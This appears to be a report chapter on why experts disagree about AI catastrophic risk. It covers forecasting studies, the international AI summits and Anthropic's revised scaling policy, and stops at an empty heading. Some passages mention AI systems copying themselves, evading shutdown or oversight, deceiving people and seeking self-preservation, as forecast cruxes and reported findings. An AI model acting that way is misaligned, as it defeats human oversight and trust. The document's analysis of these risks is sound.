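The sceptics read essays on AI risk beforehand, and most of them questioned specialists from DeepMind and other organisations. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two had to summarise each other's positions. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

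At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of catastrophe at 0.10% and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. Eight weeks later, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. The strict definition of catastrophe doesn't explain the gap, because the groups also disagreed about whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median sceptic gave that a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 32%.

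Much of the small convergence had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited policymakers' and the public's response to AI risk since the release of GPT-4. One of these three went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in AI research now seemed more likely. Early signs of agreement about the danger therefore made some of the most worried people less worried. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them, but the group's mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

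### Why the two groups still disagreed

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. The groups might have misunderstood each other, expected different events before 2030, expected different events later in the century and beyond, or held different fundamental views about the world, not just about AI.

The evidence counts against misunderstanding as the cause of the disagreement. At the end of the project, the institute asked everyone to list the best arguments on both sides, and each group's account of the other's arguments mostly matched what the other group had written. The sceptics argued that killing everyone is hard, that many things would have to go wrong in a short time, and that theories without real examples deserve little weight. The concerned group argued that progress is fast, that nobody knows how to make AI systems reliably follow human intentions,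 and that competition makes companies careless. They also expected AI systems with quite different goals to gather resources and resist shutdown, since both would help with almost any goal. Some participants still complained that the other group misunderstood them, and people can summarise an argument accurately without appreciating why others find it convincing.

The groups seemed to differ most in what they considered the normal course of events. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, so they thought human extinction within a century would take a long chain of unlikely steps. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of humans had often wiped out less intelligent species, such as the large mammals of most continents. They thought many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. They were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments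 with several steps.

A theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann helps explain why talking did not settle the disagreement. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains that rational people with identical prior probabilities must reach identical conclusions once they have common knowledge of each other's estimates and rationality. The participants knew each other's estimates well, but they started from quite different priors, and the theorem does not establish which priors are correct.

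Small changes of mind may also be normal in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of the scholars surveyed said such a project had changed beliefs, 24% said it had not, and 41% said the answer was complicated.

### The search for a decisive question

The participants spent much of their time looking for cruxes, questions whose answers would change a person's view of the larger dispute. The answers had to be known by 2030. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The institute turned the most promising into forecasting questions, and participants estimated how likely a "yes" was and how that answer would change their forecast of catastrophe.

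Suppose a forecaster gives catastrophe a 20% chance, and thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. If that event would raise her forecast to 28%, then to be consistent, she must lower it to about 15.7% if the event doesn't happen, because the two forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, must average 20%. A good crux could easily go either way and would change her forecast a lot.

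The crux that would most narrow the disagreement between the groups was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar organisation would find by the end of 2030 that leading models could devise ways of copying themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside the laboratory. On average, learning the answer would shrink the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of roughly 5%.

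The participants' forecasts of how they would change their minds look discouraging partly because the sceptics were already so sure. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% cannot consistently think they are more than 10% likely to raise that estimate above 1% later. The Forecasting Research Institute also points out that if two people expected the answer to one question to bring them together, they would already disagree less. The forecasts are therefore weak evidence about how participants would respond to a real surprise. The institute also asked about one event at a time, and several alarming events together might change people's views more than any one of them would.

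Many of the milestones people argue about would barely have changed either group's forecasts. The median member of each group would not have changed their forecast at all if the American economy grew by 4% a year until 2030, or if AI alone had written several journal articles and best-selling apps. Sceptics would have been similarly unmoved by progress in AI coding. This weakens the prediction that progress will persuade people, at least if progress just means more capable products. The sceptics wanted real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, much as the scientific norms Ajeya Cotra defends would require.

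Each group would also have revised its forecasts if its own experts revised theirs. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether the median superforecaster would put extinction from AI at 5% or more by 2030. A "yes" would have raised the median sceptic's forecast from 0.1% to 1%. For the concerned group, the most informative question was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would halve their estimates of catastrophe. A "yes" would have lowered the group's median forecast to 6%, but the median sceptic's forecast would not have changed.

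Deferring to trusted colleagues is reasonable, because they may have noticed something important. But it could also delay agreement, since everyone in a group may be waiting for the others to change their minds first. If a few respected superforecasters did so, many sceptics might follow fairly quickly.

### Near-agreement over a thousand years

The two groups' forecasts were much closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years and counted more kinds of harm. Besides extinction, these harms included a halving of the human population and average well-being below 4 out of 10. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance that AI would cause at least one of them, and the median sceptic gave 30%.

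The remaining disagreement was largely about timing. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 (the concerned group put the probability at 88%, the sceptics at 90%). But when the institute asked for the year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median answer was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics. Some sceptics thought AI would need strong physical abilities as well as mental ones to do severe harm, and that many tasks would still require people.

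The 40% and 30% figures support only limited conclusions, because nobody has a track record of forecasting a thousand years ahead, and two people can give the same total while fearing different things on the list. They can also expect the danger at different times, and someone who expects it in 2450 can reasonably leave it to later generations in a way that someone who expects it in 2045 can't.

Still, many sceptics thought their own forecasts were worryingly high. One said that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance. People who feel this way could agree with the concerned group on a priority, and perhaps even a policy, while disagreeing about the odds.

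### How evidence can widen a disagreement

The groups' final medians, 20% and 0.12%, are a starting point for working out how much evidence agreement would take. Applying a likelihood ratio means converting a probability into odds, multiplying the odds by the ratio, and converting the result back into a probability. The worried experts' 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 would raise those odds to 2.5, a probability of about 71%. The same evidence would raise the sceptics' probability from 0.12% to about 1.2%. Both groups would be much more worried, but the gap between them would grow from about 20 percentage points to about 70.

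| Likelihood ratio of the evidence | Concerned participant | Sceptic | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 (reassuring) | 2.4% | 0.012% | 2.4 |
| 1 (no new evidence) | 20% | 0.12% | 20 |
| 10 | 71% | 1.2% | 70 |
| 100 | 96% | 11% | 85 |
| 1,000 | 99.6% | 55% | 45 |
| 10,000 | 99.96% | 92% | 8 |

The gap shrinks back to its original size only when the ratio reaches about 3,300. The concerned participant's odds stay about 208 times as high as the sceptic's throughout, but percentage points matter for decisions. A government that would restrict AI at a 50% risk but not at a 5% risk would act on a ratio of 10 if it listened to the concerned participant, but would need almost 1,000 if it listened to the sceptic.

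Evidence that AI is safe would bring the worried experts and the sceptics together much faster. If AI is dangerous, their disagreement could get worse for some time before it gets better, peaking when people most need to act.

There is still hope of agreement, because the ratios of independent pieces of evidence multiply. Three independent findings with a ratio of 10 each have a combined ratio of 1,000, which is enough to take even the sceptic past 50%. Reports of chatbots lying in similar tests are not fully independent, so a thousand of them provide far less evidence than a thousand independent reports would.

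The calculation also assumes that both people accept the same ratio, and usually they don't. If METR or another group found the dangerous abilities described above, the median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1%, which implies a ratio of about 10. The median concerned participant would stay at 25%, which implies a ratio of about 1. These are medians across different people, so the ratios are rough. They probably differ because the finding would surprise the sceptics more, since they gave it a 1% chance and the concerned group gave it 25%.

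In that case, the dispute over the ratio would help, because only the sceptics would change their forecasts. In other cases it would not help. For example, published experiments in which AI models seek resources or try to preserve themselves would not have changed either group's median forecast. One concerned participant said such results were not very difficult to produce. A sceptic had already reviewed a paper claiming such a result and took it to mean only that people would not trust AI to act on its own.

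Participants may also have pictured different events when they answered the same question. A worried expert may imagine a system that resists a powerful government's attempts to turn it off, while a sceptic may imagine a minor fault that only technically fits the question.

Even deadly accidents might not bring the two groups to agree. If AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, the sceptics' median forecast would rise to only 1.3%. When the concerned participants spent about an hour on this question, their median was lower if the events happened (17%) than if they did not (23%), perhaps because they expected governments to respond. When they spent ten minutes on it, their median with the events was 37%. Because these forecasts changed so much with the time spent on them, they are not a reliable guide to how people would react.

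The two sides also disagree about more than facts. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on debates about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts the points of contention into definitions, facts, claims about cause and effect, and moral premises. Two people cannot use a likelihood ratio to settle how much risk to future generations is acceptable in return for better medicine today.

### Who changes their mind

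People who know little about AI risk are easier to persuade than people who have argued about it for years. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a talk at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argued for 13 minutes that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed the survey both before and after.

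The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power rose from the 40–60% range before the event to the 60–80% range after it. The mean rose less, from about 50% to 57%. Most people did not change their answer, but 29 of the 35 who did raised it.

Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. Of the 32 who had heard a great deal, 22% raised their estimates and 3% lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. These numbers are too small to show that experts became less worried, but they fit the pattern in the forecasting project, where people who knew the arguments well hardly changed their estimates.

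Before the talk, estimates were similar across all levels of familiarity with the subject. Afterwards, those who knew less gave higher estimates, so the talk created a disagreement between the groups. Newcomers' confidence in their answers also rose the most.

This is fairly weak evidence about how the wider public would respond. The audience chose to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study. People may also have felt some pressure to agree with him, even though the survey was anonymous. They answered immediately after the talk, so nobody knows how long the change lasted.

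The survey's wording may also have raised the numbers, since respondents had to assume that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded. In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers answered a nearly identical question without that assumption, and their median estimate was 5% and their mean 16.2%. A mean so far above the median implies that a minority of researchers gave much higher estimates. The median estimate was well above that of the sceptics in the forecasting project and well below that of the concerned group.

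### What forecasters have learned since

AI progress has since surprised both sides. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025, as Kestin and Soares note. Across the 38 tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall, and both had underestimated AI progress.

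These results should make both groups expect powerful AI sooner, but it is less clear that they should change anyone's forecast of catastrophe. The sceptics had already said most advances in capability would not make them much more worried. The scores also give outsiders no strong reason to trust one group over the other. Most of the 2023 project's questions will resolve by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* says the questions resolving then should help show whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about long-term existential risks. Anyone who wants to use the answer to decide how to regulate AI will have to wait several years.

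### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a fuller defence of the sceptics' expectation of slow change. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. A laboratory can build a more capable model in months, but hospitals and factories have to reorganise their work before they can use it, and they adopt it cautiously where mistakes are dangerous. On this view, people will have time to notice and correct problems, and governments should concentrate on making society resilient to many possible failures.

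This is a serious reason for doubting predictions of sudden catastrophe. A person could accept every benchmark result, expect AI to be useful and keep improving, and still hold this view. It is a weaker reason for doubting dangers that don't require wide adoption. A company can use a new model for its own research long before most hospitals have bought the previous one, and an attacker can use a model without reorganising anything.

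Narayanan and Kapoor have also argued that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from thousands of earlier fires, but there are no earlier AI catastrophes to count and no accepted theory for calculating the chance of one. Nobody can check the forecasters' accuracy in time to inform policy, either. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge much of this. Most evidence that people can forecast well comes from questions about politics and world affairs that resolve within two years, and one of the sceptics in their study called long-term forecasts of this kind very unreliable.

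At the end of the project, the sceptics' estimates of the risk of catastrophe ranged from 0.0001% to 2%. For a catastrophe that would kill eight billion people, the expected number of deaths is 8,000 at the lowest estimate and 160 million at the highest. A government that listened only to sceptics could still justify almost any policy by choosing which forecaster to rely on.

A government that ignores the estimates and leaves AI companies alone is still acting as if the risk is low enough to accept. Critics of the estimates can reasonably reply that officials should look for policies that make sense across a wide range of probabilities. But some policies, such as a long halt to frontier AI development, are hard to justify without some view of how likely disaster is.

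### Separating evidence from ignorance

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) suggests a way to make such estimates more informative. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe, and Lohn thinks a single probability mixes up what experts know with what they don't know.

He illustrates this with a six-sided die. A person has seen three of the sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so what Lohn calls the Belief in rolling a star is 1/6. At most four sides could have stars, so the Plausibility is 4/6. Asked for a probability, the person might reasonably say 1/3, because one of the three sides they have seen has a star. All three numbers are sensible, but they measure different things.

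For AI risk, Lohn divides an expert's view into certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance, which together add up to one. The probability of catastrophe is the first certainty divided by the sum of the two certainties. He applies this to the groups' initial forecasts. A sceptic with 0.0005 for catastrophe, 0.4995 against it and 0.5 for ignorance has a probability of 0.1%. A concerned expert with 0.0005 for, 0.0015 against and 0.998 for ignorance has a probability of 25%. The two would agree completely about the strength of the evidence for catastrophe, but disagree about the evidence against it and about how much they don't know.

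Lohn does not claim that the real participants thought this way, but from their arguments he expects that the concerned group had stronger evidence for catastrophe in mind and the sceptics stronger evidence against it. Nobody asked them, so it is unknown how much of the gap came from ignorance. He recommends that policymakers keep asking experts for probabilities, but also ask separately how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe.

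Officials can ask these useful questions without learning any mathematics, but combining the answers is harder. Lohn gives the example of two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If they are ignorant about the remaining cases, their combined Belief is 32% and the Plausibility is 100%. If they are instead certain that no catastrophe will happen in those cases, the combined Belief falls to 3% or 4%, depending on which of two standard rules the analyst uses. The choice of rule matters much more for the Plausibility, which is about 4% under one and 32% under the other, so an official could choose the rule that gives a more reassuring or more alarming number.

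## The AI summits, from a shared declaration to separate agendas

The forecasters who debated AI risk in April and May 2023 could not agree on a probability. On 30 May, as their project was ending, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, the one-sentence warning about extinction, which people could sign without giving a probability. Governments then sought their own agreement at four summits between November 2023 and February 2026. They went furthest on severe risks at the second summit, but had stopped mentioning those risks by the fourth.

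### Why so many people could sign the 2023 statement

*A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that more than 350 researchers, engineers and executives signed a statement warning that AI poses a risk of extinction. They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won a Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Several Chinese professors also signed.

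Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, deliberately kept the statement to 22 words. He told Roose that he wanted to unite experts who disagreed about which dangers mattered most and how to prevent them, and that listing 30 possible interventions would have diluted the message. The Future of Life Institute's letter, two months earlier, had called for a specific policy, a pause, and few people at the leading laboratories signed it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that the letter lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (2023) observes that the statement he did sign had hardly more technical nuance.

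A researcher who wanted to stop building frontier AI could sign the statement without giving anything up, and so could an executive who wanted to build it first because he thought his rivals were careless. Many signatories favoured particular policies. A week earlier, for example, Altman and two colleagues had proposed an international agency for AI similar to the one for nuclear energy. If Hendrycks had added that proposal to the statement, he would probably have lost some signatories.

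The centre also wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts took these risks seriously. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had worried only in private, and it probably worked within the field. Outsiders had reason to be more suspicious, because a company that calls its product dangerously powerful also advertises its power. *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (Los Angeles Times, 2023) raised the question of whether the warning was a marketing ploy. A marketing motive might explain some executives' signatures, but not those of university professors, or of Hinton, who had just quit Google to speak more freely.

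### Bletchley Park and Seoul

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1–2 November 2023. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed on a declaration. UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) recognises the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, and mentions deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control". UK Government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes the agreement as "a shared consensus on the opportunities and risks of AI".

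The governments were vaguer about what they would do. They resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks of frontier AI, and accepted that their approaches might differ depending on national circumstances. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" occur five times in the declaration. It contains no estimate of how likely a catastrophe is and no promise to restrict anything. Their most definite plans were to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to meet again in 2024.

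Governments were more specific in Seoul in May 2024. Ten countries and the EU signed a general declaration, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement, which appears in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The ministers described two kinds of severe risk. A model might help terrorists or other non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons. It might also evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying and adapting itself without permission. The crux that the 2023 forecasters expected to narrow their disagreement most included evidence of self-copying.

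The ministers also planned to define thresholds for when a model's risks would become severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit. This was a first step from agreeing on the risks towards agreeing on policy. Chinese officials joined the discussions, but MLex (2024) reports that China was not part of the agreements. Brazil and Ireland, which had also been at Bletchley, did not sign either, though Ireland's absence means little because the EU signed. Mexico and New Zealand were new signatories.

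Sixteen AI companies, at least one of them Chinese, made separate promises in Seoul. Those that had not already published safety frameworks agreed to do so before the next summit. Michelle Donelan, the UK technology secretary, said in the government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* that the companies were setting levels of risk beyond which they would not release a model.

### A common account of the evidence

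The countries at Bletchley also commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report, a regular review, chaired by Bengio, of the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI. For the 2026 edition, 29 nations, the United Nations, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each nominated a member of an advisory panel, and more than 100 experts contributed. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) states that the experts had full discretion over the content. A government can refuse to sign a summit declaration until the others change a sentence it dislikes, but it has no such power over the report.

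The report makes no policy recommendations, so governments with different policies can support it more easily. According to the Australian Government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2026), the experts found that AI had continued to improve and that evidence of real harm was increasing. They sorted the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole, such as changes in the labour market.

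The experts recorded a range of possibilities rather than a single forecast on the most disputed question, how fast AI will advance. According to the passage quoted by the law firm Wiggin, progress up to 2030 might slow or level off because of shortages of data or energy, continue at its current rate, or "accelerate dramatically", for example if AI systems begin to speed up AI research.

This is a fair account of what people know, but a minister who expects AI progress to stall and one who expects it to speed up can both cite it. They may agree on the range of possible outcomes and still prepare for different ones. The evidence on present systems is also confusing because their abilities are so uneven. In early 2026, a model that could solve Olympiad mathematics problems might still fail to count the letters in a word.

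Experts have also had trouble keeping up with AI. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that one report a year could not capture the pace of change, so they started publishing updates between editions. The updates give officials the evidence sooner, which helps with part of the problem that worried Ajeya Cotra.

### The evidence dilemma

The 2026 report uses the term "evidence dilemma" for a choice policymakers face because AI is progressing quickly. If they act early, they have to rely on weak evidence and may write rules that are unnecessary or aimed at the wrong danger. If they wait for strong evidence, the harm may already have happened.

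Suppose laboratory tests suggest that a new model could help an amateur grow a dangerous virus, but nobody has checked whether amateurs with the model do better than those without it. A proper trial would take a year. A government could block the model until the trial ends, which might needlessly deprive hospitals of a useful tool, or allow it in the meantime and risk an outbreak.

The EU has leaned towards acting early. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, praises the risk management procedures for frontier AI in the first drafts of an EU code of practice. The Trump administration has leaned towards waiting, and Vice President JD Vance spoke against an "overly precautionary regulatory regime", as the Law Gazette reports. Britain has put money into gathering better evidence through its AI Security Institute. These choices probably reflect what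 each government stands to lose as well as how it reads the evidence. Unnecessary rules would hurt the United States more than most countries because so many leading AI companies are American.

The thresholds planned in Seoul were a partial solution to the dilemma, much like the fire alarm for AI that Katja Grace suggested building. But the declaration that governments endorsed in New Delhi 21 months later contains no thresholds.

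### Paris

France called its February 2025 summit the AI Action Summit. Krishnamurthy's *AI Action Summit* (2025) reports that delegates discussed AI's demand for energy while risks were pushed aside. The final statement was about "inclusive and sustainable" AI, and the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* describes it as a pledge to develop the technology in an open and ethical way. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the think tank CSIS, counts 61 countries and regional blocs that signed, including China and India. France also announced more than €109 billion of investment.

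The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement, for nearly opposite reasons. A British spokesperson said it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. The Americans gave no official reason, but CSIS reports that they disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity and diversity. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* reports that several other countries from the Bletchley process also refused, and quotes Vance telling the summit, "I am not here to talk about AI safety." He warned that too much regulation could kill the industry, and that countries that bought cheap technology from authoritarian states would give those states access to their information systems. President Emmanuel Macron also wanted less red tape but, DW reports, thought some regulation was needed for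 people to trust AI.

### New Delhi

India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 drew far more support. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) lists 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers. The Indian government magazine New India Samachar (2026) later put the total at 91. The United States, Britain, China and Russia all endorsed the declaration.

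The word "risk" does not appear in the declaration. The closest passage to the subject calls for a better understanding of "potential security aspects" and supports "industry-led voluntary measures". The rest is mostly about access to AI, skills, science, energy and economic growth. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it. Russia, Ukraine, Iran, Israel and the United States all endorsed the declaration, which they could hardly have done if it had required much of them.

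In New Delhi, companies voluntarily promised to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems, which should help researchers study the effects on jobs, and to test the systems in more languages and cultures. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about losing control of AI, thought it a good sign that companies had made any commitments, and hoped these would lead to binding agreements. But *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science policy, rejected central oversight of AI and urged countries to build on American technology. The Indian government expected more than $200 billion of investment over two years, and some visitors told Nolan that the event felt like a trade fair.

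### The case for a wider agenda

Some people think the summits improved. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a shift from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits throughout the world. Three African countries agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, and 12 endorsed the New Delhi declaration. The United States and China control about 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, so most other governments have no frontier AI to restrain. Their immediate problem is getting access to it.

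Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, said in New Delhi that every government and hospital needs control of "the turn-on and turn-off button". He feared that foreign suppliers could cut off a service, while the governments at Bletchley had worried about people losing control of the AI itself. European officials had grown more worried about relying on American companies after President Trump tried to acquire Greenland. Bengio, who chaired the safety report, shared the concern and spoke against a world in which two countries each control a part, so he evidently did not consider the wider agenda a distraction.

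The United Nations linked AI safety to development before the summits did so this explicitly. Shortly before the Seoul summit, the General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, adopted by consensus a resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. Britain, by contrast, had chosen whom to invite to Bletchley. A poor country has little reason to accept rules about a distant catastrophe from a group of mostly richer countries that ignores its present needs. Testing AI systems in more languages may also reduce severe risks, because a safeguard that works in English can fail in Hindi or Swahili.

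These are good reasons to add subjects to the agenda, but they don't explain why the severe risks had to be removed. At Bletchley, governments covered bias, privacy, human rights, the digital divide and catastrophic harm in the same declaration. In Seoul, ministers made inclusivity one of their three main aims and still wrote the most detailed passage on severe risks of any summit. The New Delhi Declaration doesn't mention bias, privacy or human rights either. It does more for countries that want to use AI, but people concerned about algorithmic discrimination have as much reason to be disappointed as people who fear extinction.

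### Two explanations for the change

One explanation is that governments never really agreed in 2023 and had only found words that everyone could accept. If so, support should have fallen once the words became specific. China did drop out at Seoul, then signed again in Paris, where the text was more general. But 27 other countries, including the United States, signed the Seoul statement, which covered models that evade human oversight. Several governments also went beyond statements and spent money after Bletchley, though little compared with the cost of giving up a profitable technology. By the Seoul summit, the United States, Japan and Singapore had all followed Britain in creating AI safety institutes, according to the UK Government.

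The other explanation is that the agreement was real and other interests displaced it. The American record fits this explanation better. The United States signed at Bletchley and Seoul under President Biden, then refused to sign in Paris a few weeks after Trump took office. AI had not become more reassuring in those weeks. Money also became more prominent at each of the last two summits.

People seem to have kept worrying about AI's dangers after their governments stopped writing about them. Mark Brakel, of the Future of Life Institute, told Nolan that loss of control and other dangers were "discussed in the corridors with greater urgency than ever" in New Delhi but didn't reach the official outcome. Brakel's organisation campaigns on these dangers, so he may have had more such conversations than most delegates. If he is right, worries that the 2023 statement had made public became private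 again over the course of the summits. Officials may believe in a danger without knowing whether other governments would acknowledge it.

Britain's behaviour does not fit either explanation well. A new government took office in July 2024 and still refused to sign in Paris because it found the text too weak on security, which suggests real conviction. A year later it endorsed a declaration in New Delhi that was no stronger on security and perhaps weaker. Either the objection mattered less than it had seemed, or Britain did not want to refuse alone once the United States had signed.

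The choice of host probably affected the declarations as well. Britain wanted to lead on safety, France wanted investment, and India wanted wider access to AI and a larger role in shaping it. If India had hosted in 2023 and Britain in 2026, the declarations might have shown the opposite trend, so they are an imperfect record of what governments believed.

Governments probably shared a belief in 2023 that AI could cause a catastrophe, but they never agreed on how likely it was or how much they would give up to prevent it. That made the belief easy to set aside when it conflicted with the pursuit of investment and national advantage. Governments could change course without breaking a promise because, unlike the companies in Seoul, none had promised at Bletchley or Seoul to hold back a model.

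## Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause, and the weight of investment

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, made such a promise before the Seoul summit. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, it pledged not to train or release a dangerous model until it had adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge except in limited circumstances. By November it had agreed to buy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing power and had gone public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Money probably influenced the change, but pressure from competitors explains it better than the share sale or the computing contracts, many of which came later.

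### The old promise and the new one

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Under the policy's if-then rules, Anthropic would have to add stricter protections against misuse and theft if, for example, a model became able to help people make biological weapons. The commitment did not depend on what other companies did.

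Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) still commits the company to delay in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, which Anthropic judges could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument about its own. Anthropic will then delay until it can do the same.

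Neither promise applies if Anthropic is level with a careless rival, which is quite likely. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* notes that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has led the market for long. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead of everyone else and builds a model that it can't show to be safe. It can spend those months on safety work, but the promise lapses when a rival gets close, even if the work isn't finished. The old policy would have required Anthropic to keep waiting.

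Anthropic could always revise the policy that contained the pledge, and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. In place of the pledge, it now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it does not treat as hard commitments, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Outside experts must review a report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information.

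### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic's main argument in the new policy was that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and more careful companies would fall too far behind to study safety properly. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet.

In a post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) also admitted that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing these tests does not show that a model would help an amateur make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

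Some safeguards may be impossible for any company to provide alone. The research organisation RAND has described a security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers. RAND considers it "currently not possible" and thinks reaching it will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but decided this would undermine the policy's intent.

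The original policy was partly meant to create consensus. When a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic would add safeguards and use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to do the same. It hoped that by the time it needed the hardest safeguards, "the world would clearly see the dangers". Two and a half years later, it reported that the thresholds had produced some agreement, but much less than it had hoped. It wrote that government engagement on safety was not "happening organically as AI becomes more capable".

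This is evidence against the prediction that progress will persuade people by itself, from a company that had based part of its safety plan on that prediction. But Anthropic was explaining why it had withdrawn a promise, so it had a reason to emphasise the obstacles. The plan also partly worked. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version, and California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require frontier developers to publish such frameworks. Companies and governments agreed on disclosure without agreeing that the danger justified stopping.

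GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, cautiously welcomes the change in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave commitments in place that it won't follow. It values the new reports but notes that they still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose. It also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

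Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* is harsher, and the claim in its title is hard to dismiss. Anthropic's best evidence that it kept its word is the stricter safeguards it activated in May 2025, which it says came at a reasonable cost. A pause would have cost far more, and Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before it had to decide whether to keep it.

A problem with the argument about competition is that every leading company can use it. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each believe that a less careful rival would take over if they stopped, none of them stops, and each can point to the others as the reason. They may all be right about what their rivals would do. But an expensive pause by one company would have given outsiders better evidence than its statements that it believed in the danger, because a company that did not believe in it would be unlikely to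 pay for a pause.

### The money at stake

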